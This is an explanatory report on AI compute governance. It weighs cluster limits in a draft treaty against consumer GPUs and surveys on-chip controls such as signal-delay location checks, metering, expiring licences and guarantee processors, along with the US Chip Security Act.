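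Models that fit on one consumer card must trail the frontier by more than open models in general, because they also have to be small. An RTX 5090's 32 GB can hold at most about 64 billion weights at 4 bits each, with no room left for the key-value cache. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues list among models trained at a scale near the frontier, has about 120 billion weights and takes up roughly 60 GB. The extra gap depends on the task. A small model may summarise a document well but do badly at a long programming job.

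None of the main proposals would stop people from running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues consider that infeasible because so many models' weights are already public. They would instead ban training these models further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

A lag gives governments time to prepare. If a model in a data centre learns to find serious flaws in software, for example, defenders have until a similar model runs on home computers to fix them. Sastry and colleagues see this as a main benefit of compute governance. They expect risky abilities to spread to hardware that nobody can govern, and want society to use its most powerful models to build defences first.

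### A limit of 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues want stricter limits because they believe AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility.

They chose 16 partly because of how long training would take. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and that the chips reach half their peak speed:

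```
16 H100s × 1,979 trillion × 50%  ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
10²² FLOP (monitoring begins)    ≈ 7 days
10²⁴ FLOP (training is banned)   ≈ 2 years
```

Someone with fewer than 16 H100s could therefore train small models freely but would find it impractical to train one large enough to be banned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would make it harder to train powerful models in secret, but it would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8.

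Other rules have set much higher thresholds. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes at least 50,000 H100s. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 starts at about 750 H100s.

People with one or two gaming cards would be well below the treaty's limit. On the same assumptions, a single RTX 5090 would take about nine months to reach 10²² FLOP and 75 years to reach 10²⁴. Larger groups of ordinary hardware are harder to classify. Scher and colleagues write that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips, and their definition includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. A group of chips is over the limit if its total speed or total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The table applies both tests to hardware from earlier sections.

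| Hardware | Number needed to exceed the speed limit | Number needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | about 51 | 17 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra, 512 GB | unknown | 3 |
| Tesla AI4 | 55–147 | 81 |

Many university clusters have a few hundred GPUs and would need monitoring. Three of the largest Mac Studios would also cross the limit if their unified memory counts, and Apple advertises linking four of them. The definition includes chips that are in the same place, so read literally, it also covers a gaming café with 48 RTX 4090s and a car park with 81 recent Teslas.

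These cases are flaws in a first draft, in which Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and leave a precise definition of AI chips to an annex. They could exempt cars and gaming computers by purpose, but a purpose test would have the same weaknesses as it does in the export rules. Owners of small clusters might also have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not consider very burdensome because cloud customers already work that way. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, which would affect people below the limit.

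Improving algorithms create a larger problem for the treaty. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after three years 0.6 of an H100, or about one and a half RTX 5090s, could train what 16 H100s can train today. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research that would make training more efficient. This would preserve gamers' privacy but limit the freedom of the thousands or tens of thousands of specialists they say it would affect.

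### Plan A and the fear for home computers

Plan A would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander answers critics who called this a global surveillance state by comparing it to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, but the drug still costs about $14 a month and most people never notice the rules. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

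The essay's case that personal computers are safe rests on Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to assemble in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth, Plan A suggests capping production with tradable permits or redesigning consumer chips so that they could not train AI.

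Alexander's arguments about hardware fit phones better than gaming cards. He is right that a device costing less than an H100, which he prices at $40,000, does not contain this type of chip, but an RTX 5090 has about 42% of an H100's export score. He also dismisses the idea of combining hundreds of small chips to equal one H100, but two or three RTX 5090s would match its peak speed. Their smaller memory and slower links make them much less useful for large training runs, though they are still far closer to an H100 than a phone is.

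One commenter on Astral Codex Ten was less worried about laptops than about a powerful home workstation built from old server parts, and feared manufacturers would lock the hardware to stop certain uses. Others doubted that anyone could build a consumer chip that couldn't train AI, since graphics and neural networks both depend on multiplying matrices.

Defenders replied that a law can restrict chips optimised for AI and leave a wide margin between them and unrestricted chips. That is plausible today for very large training runs. But gaming cards already have tensor cores, so they differ from AI chips mainly in memory, the links between chips and the number used together. A rule about clusters therefore fits the difference better than a rule about chip designs. Manufacturers can make a card worse at AI, as Nvidia has done, but it can still do AI work.

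Another reader predicted that the rules would keep expanding, because chipmakers would design products just below the limit, those products would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would widen the rules in response. Export controls have followed part of this pattern. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall below the limits in 2022–23, and regulators then tightened the rules. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article, compares the danger to facial recognition, which police may introduce to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. The draft treaty would make such expansion easier in one respect, because the head of its technical body could immediately lower the cluster limit for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk.

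Alexander answers that people already accept more intrusive rules. Banks track small purchases, and the US government's January 2026 rules on selling chips to China require sellers to check their customers and send chips for independent testing. These examples show that chip rules need not change daily life. But Alexander admits that he had not heard of the January rules when the government introduced them, which supports the critics' worry.

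Plan A would harm home users most directly by stopping companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search computers for existing models, but hobbyists would get no better ones to run on their GPUs. Alexander acknowledges this as a real loss of freedom, though he doubts that companies will still give models away if training them costs billions of dollars. Plan A would instead require developers to publish their methods, which would help other companies and countries but not someone with one GPU.

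The workstation owner proposed a compromise limit that rises as home hardware improves. That would suit Sastry and colleagues' view that the main risks come from the newest and largest models. Scher and colleagues could not accept it, because they think any model past a certain ability could be catastrophic. As algorithms improve, models need less computing power to reach that ability, so the limit would have to fall.

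## Controls built into chips

Rules about exports and large clusters are hard to enforce if regulators can't tell where chips are or what they are doing. Some researchers therefore want to build the checks into the hardware. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or beside a chip that reports on, limits or verifies its use. There are four main proposals:

- location verification, which checks the country or building a chip is in
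- metering, which counts the operations a chip does
- renewable licences, which let a chip run only until its permission expires
- a guarantee processor, a separate secure chip that monitors an AI chip and enforces rules on it

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips. The table includes the four proposals and three alternatives. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. "Research needed" means a mechanism seems possible but has no working prototype.

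| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | deployable now |
| Records that cloud companies keep for billing | deployable now |
| Location verification by software | near-term |
| Location verification in tamper-resistant hardware | research needed |
| Metering on the chip | research needed |
| Renewable licences | near-term if built on existing security features, research needed if they must resist a government |
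| Guarantee processor | research needed |
| Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically | speculative |

The ratings are one computer scientist's reading of published work, not the result of tests. Ansari used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. The method needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, and a chip with a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

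1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip. Nobody can prepare a reply in advance because the number is new each time.
4. The landmark halves the total time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The chip can't be farther away than the result.

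Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought an Nvidia GPU, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply after 4 milliseconds:

```
4 ms ÷ 2               = 2 ms each way
2 ms × 200 km per ms   = 400 km at most
```

The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. A reply from there through fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds, so the GPU is not in China. It could still be in Singapore or on Sumatra, since parts of both are within 400 km. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious regulator would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The limit would then be 600 km, which still rules out Hainan.

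The measured time also includes the chip's calculation, delays in network equipment and detours in the cable route. This extra time can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A reply after 25 milliseconds would establish only that the chip is within 2,500 km of the landmark, so an honest owner would have to prove its location in another way. Landmarks therefore need to be close to the large data centres they check.

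The method is precise enough for most export controls. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor, just across the Malaysian border, but it is easily enough to tell either from China. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach into data centres, according to Transformer.

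Location checks would also be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen landmark servers. Transformer reports a higher estimate from IAPS of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. At that rate, 500 servers would cost $12.5 million a year, about the price of 500 H100s. A trial with H100s used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, so a full system might need few new ones.

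The main weakness is the private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Without the key, a smuggler would gain nothing by relaying messages through a computer in Malaysia, because the chip in China would still have to sign each one and the reply would take too long. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than hardware ones, but argues that software checks would still deter large operations because a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

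### What Nvidia's chips can already do

Nvidia's H100 already has much of what a location check needs. According to Ansari, Nvidia stores secret keys in each chip during manufacture, and the chip runs firmware (its built-in software) only if it has a valid signature. The chip can also produce a signed report on its identity and state. Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who want to keep their data private, not for governments.

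In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that collects readings from each server and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation, it also verifies the chips' identity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates the GPUs' location from server readings and communication delays.

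On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during government audits.

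The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China by October 2025. It works only if a server's owner installs it, which a smuggler would not do. It probably helps most by letting honest customers prove where their chips are, so investigators can concentrate on the rest.

### Metering and workload monitoring

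A meter would show how much computing a chip has done. An H100 at full speed on 16-bit numbers does about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days. If a regulator limited each of 100 H100s to that amount for the month, together they could do at most 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty would ban a training run.

The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power. Using them would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat, because Nvidia built the counters for finding faults and owners can reach them through the firmware. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, proposes thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which would stop part of the chip when its allowance ran out. With 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would use 400 million transistors,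 or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would leave enough room for protection against tampering.

Metering measures the amount of work but not its purpose. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a program could recognise training from nine basic readings, including power use, temperature and memory use. The tests covered training, inference and unrelated work on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to the B200. The program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without access to any data or weights. For the same text, training uses about three times as much energy as inference, because it also works backwards through the network.

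The program was less reliable when the researchers disguised the training. It detected 43% to 87% of attempts in the hardest tests, where the disguise was designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the program. It also wrongly identified about 3% of other work as training. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs running only inference, that would mean about 300 false alarms at a time.

These results depend on genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide if the owner of the chips might cheat:

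- The owner cannot change the readings on the chip.
- The owner cannot replace them on their way to the regulator.
- The owner cannot swap the monitoring program for a more lenient one.

The study is therefore good evidence that a regulator could recognise training from simple measurements, but it does not solve the problem of securing those measurements.

### Licences that expire

A renewable licence would let a regulator keep some control after a chip has left the country. In one version, the chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number and a fixed amount of work. The chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance as it runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

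One proposal from the research organisation RAND would cut a GPU without a valid licence to 1% of its normal performance, leaving an H100 with about 10 trillion FLOP/s. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already in their processors. This shows that the commercial version works, but Intel's customers have less reason to break the lock than a country cut off from AI chips would.

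Licences would work against smuggling without anyone having to find the chip, since a smuggler could not renew them. But they raise the same worry as Plan A, that one country could shut down another's data centres. Ansari expects many governments to reject such a power, and rates remote disablement as politically speculative. One proposed safeguard would require the approval of several governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

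Foreign suspicion of its chips is already a commercial problem for Nvidia. After Chinese authorities questioned the chips' security in 2025, the company replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. Location checks don't require a kill switch, but Transformer reports that Nvidia sees both as threats to its customers' trust.

### A separate guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed design in which a guarantee processor would sit next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and check the data going in and out. The processor could count operations, limit which other chips the AI chip communicates with, and record which model or data the owner used. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its keys or permanently disable the AI chip.

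The processor could be much simpler than an AI chip and therefore easier to secure. Engineers could add it to existing chips if they had physical access to them. Scher and Thiergart think a version that only verified location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A version that inspected all traffic would be harder to build, because it would have to check data as fast as the chip transfers it. An H100 sends data to other GPUs at 450 GB/s, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how much checking it all would reduce performance.

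Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become common. If work started in 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between 2032 and 2035. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for a few governments to impose such features until sometime between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but they suggest that on-chip controls could arrive too late for the governments that want them.

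### Security objections

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider built-in security features the most transparent way to check what a chip has done, but also see severe unsolved problems. They give several reasons for doubt:

- Similar features have often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component from Intel, and in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in related technologies from Intel and AMD.
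- Chipmakers gain more from speed and early release than from security. Nvidia's AI chips lack a separate area used only for security, and the company offered no rewards to outsiders who found flaws.
- In an agreement between rivals, each country would have to trust chips that the other might have designed, made and kept in its own buildings.
- Manufacturers cannot fix some hardware flaws after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

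Baker and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, separate devices that could record samples of the data moving between chips or measure the chips' power use. Both sides could examine the devices beforehand, and engineers could add some to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These need little new technology, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

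The strength of these objections depends on who is likely to cheat. Ansari distinguishes companies, well-funded groups and governments. A government laboratory might be able to extract the key from one chip, but repeating this for thousands would be impractical. A built-in check could therefore catch most smugglers and still be inadequate for a treaty between the United States and China, where a government could also tamper with the design before production.

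### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad that shows whether a chip has been diverted to a prohibited destination.

The mechanism could be much simpler than a location check on the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version of the act that also allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Companies' own declarations are another option, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an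 owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply, and the March version gave the department a year to impose the requirement. The bill would not let the government disable a chip. An earlier draft excluded consumer hardware and devices that run AI outside data centres, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The objection has some force against a worldwide system, which nobody has tried. It is weaker against the March version of the bill, which requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law and accepts ordinary audits. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, also notes that Nvidia had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to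 develop".

Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia went further in private. According to Newsroom America, he recalled that its representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is one supporter's account, but Fleet Intelligence makes it plausible. Reuters also reported in 2025 that independent experts agreed with Foster that Nvidia's chips already had much of the technology.

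According to Infobae, Nvidia said in October 2026 that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests a much larger problem, although nobody has documented most of that total chip by chip. Support for the bill grew in November, when a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, drew wide attention. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

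The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to include it in the final text. Congress still had to pass that text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have operating licences.

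### Which checks suit which chips

Most of these proposals assume that a company sells a chip and then loses track of it. That describes Nvidia's data-centre GPUs well, but not Google's, Apple's or Tesla's chips.

| Chip | What a regulator needs to know | Most suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Exported data-centre chip, such as Nvidia's B200 | whether it is still with an approved buyer | location verification, backed by inspections |
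| Chip in its designer's own data centre, such as most TPUs | what work it is doing | reports and inspections of the data centre |
| Chip inside a phone or car | usually nothing | none for individual devices |
| Consumer GPU | whether someone has gathered many in one place | sales monitoring and rules for large clusters |

Smugglers often buy chips legally through a company in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China, according to Erich Grunewald of IAPS in Transformer's article. The first buyer may then disappear. A location check lets investigators test the chip without that buyer's help, or at least notice that the chip has stopped responding. Licences would add more control, but they are not ready and foreign buyers have good reason to object.

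Google doesn't need location checks on the TPUs in its own buildings. Alphabet already tracks their location to prevent theft, according to two people cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. An on-chip meter would also be weak evidence for a regulator checking Google, because Google would have designed it. But location checks would suit the TPUs that Google now sells to outsiders, as they would exported GPUs.

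Scher and Thiergart propose that governments declare their data centres and let inspectors check a random sample of chips, with cameras to detect later removals. If an operator had secretly removed 1% of the 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod, inspectors who checked 300 positions at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. These inspections could begin immediately if governments agreed to let the inspectors in.

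Checking what the chips do is harder. An Ironwood pod at full speed could do about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at 16 bits. The draft treaty's limit for a single training run is less than 2% of that. Google's records would therefore have to account for more than 98% of the pod's computing capacity to rule out a banned run. Inspectors could compare the records with the pod's power use and rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues consider such methods promising, but the methods need more research.

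The US remote-access rule, which Holland & Knight calls a data-centre end-use control, already applies to whole facilities. Such a rule works the same way for TPUs, GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

Phones and cars already have many of the features that the proposals would add to AI chips. Owners can lock a lost iPhone remotely, and Tesla sends software to its cars over the air. Such devices can also be secure. Baker and colleagues note that people commonly removed Apple's software restrictions from iPhones in the early 2010s, but that publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

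Building controls into the chips in phones, cars and robots would bring little benefit. It would take at least 55 of Tesla's AI4 computers to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. A location check on a phone would also reveal where its owner was, and a mistaken lock could leave someone without a phone or car in an emergency. If Tesla puts its AI5 chips in training clusters, a regulator could apply the rules for data centres to those clusters and exempt the robots.

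Nvidia has in the past limited the performance of some consumer GPUs at particular kinds of work, such as cryptocurrency mining, while leaving games unaffected. This is a precedent for restricting AI work on consumer GPUs, though users found ways around some of the mining limits. Rahman and Tajdari's program recognised training on consumer GPUs too, but they note that governance proposals generally leave out consumer hardware.

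### The cost of adding makers

A system that covers only Nvidia's chips needs one set of keys, one type of firmware and one company's cooperation. Each additional maker adds another design for the regulator to examine. All makers could use the same landmark servers, but each would have to protect its own keys, sign its chips' replies in an agreed format and fix its own flaws. Scher and Thiergart list the need to coordinate designs across many companies as a main difficulty of on-chip location checks.

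A monitoring program built for one chip doesn't automatically work on another. Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia GPUs. A program trained on a variety of them worked well on a GPU model not included in its training, but one trained on a single consumer card often failed on data-centre GPUs. A version for TPUs would probably need new measurements from TPUs.

The benefit of each addition gets smaller. The table adds up the makers' shares of AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026.

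| Makers covered | Share of computing power shipped |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% |
| Nvidia and Google | 87.9% |
| Nvidia, Google and Amazon | 92.5% |
| Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | 96.6% |
| the same four and Huawei | 99.8% |

A regulator could cover most of Google's chips by inspecting a limited number of data centres. Location checks on Nvidia and AMD chips would cover most of the chips that American companies sell to others. Huawei's chips are out of reach of American law, so controls on them would require an agreement with China.
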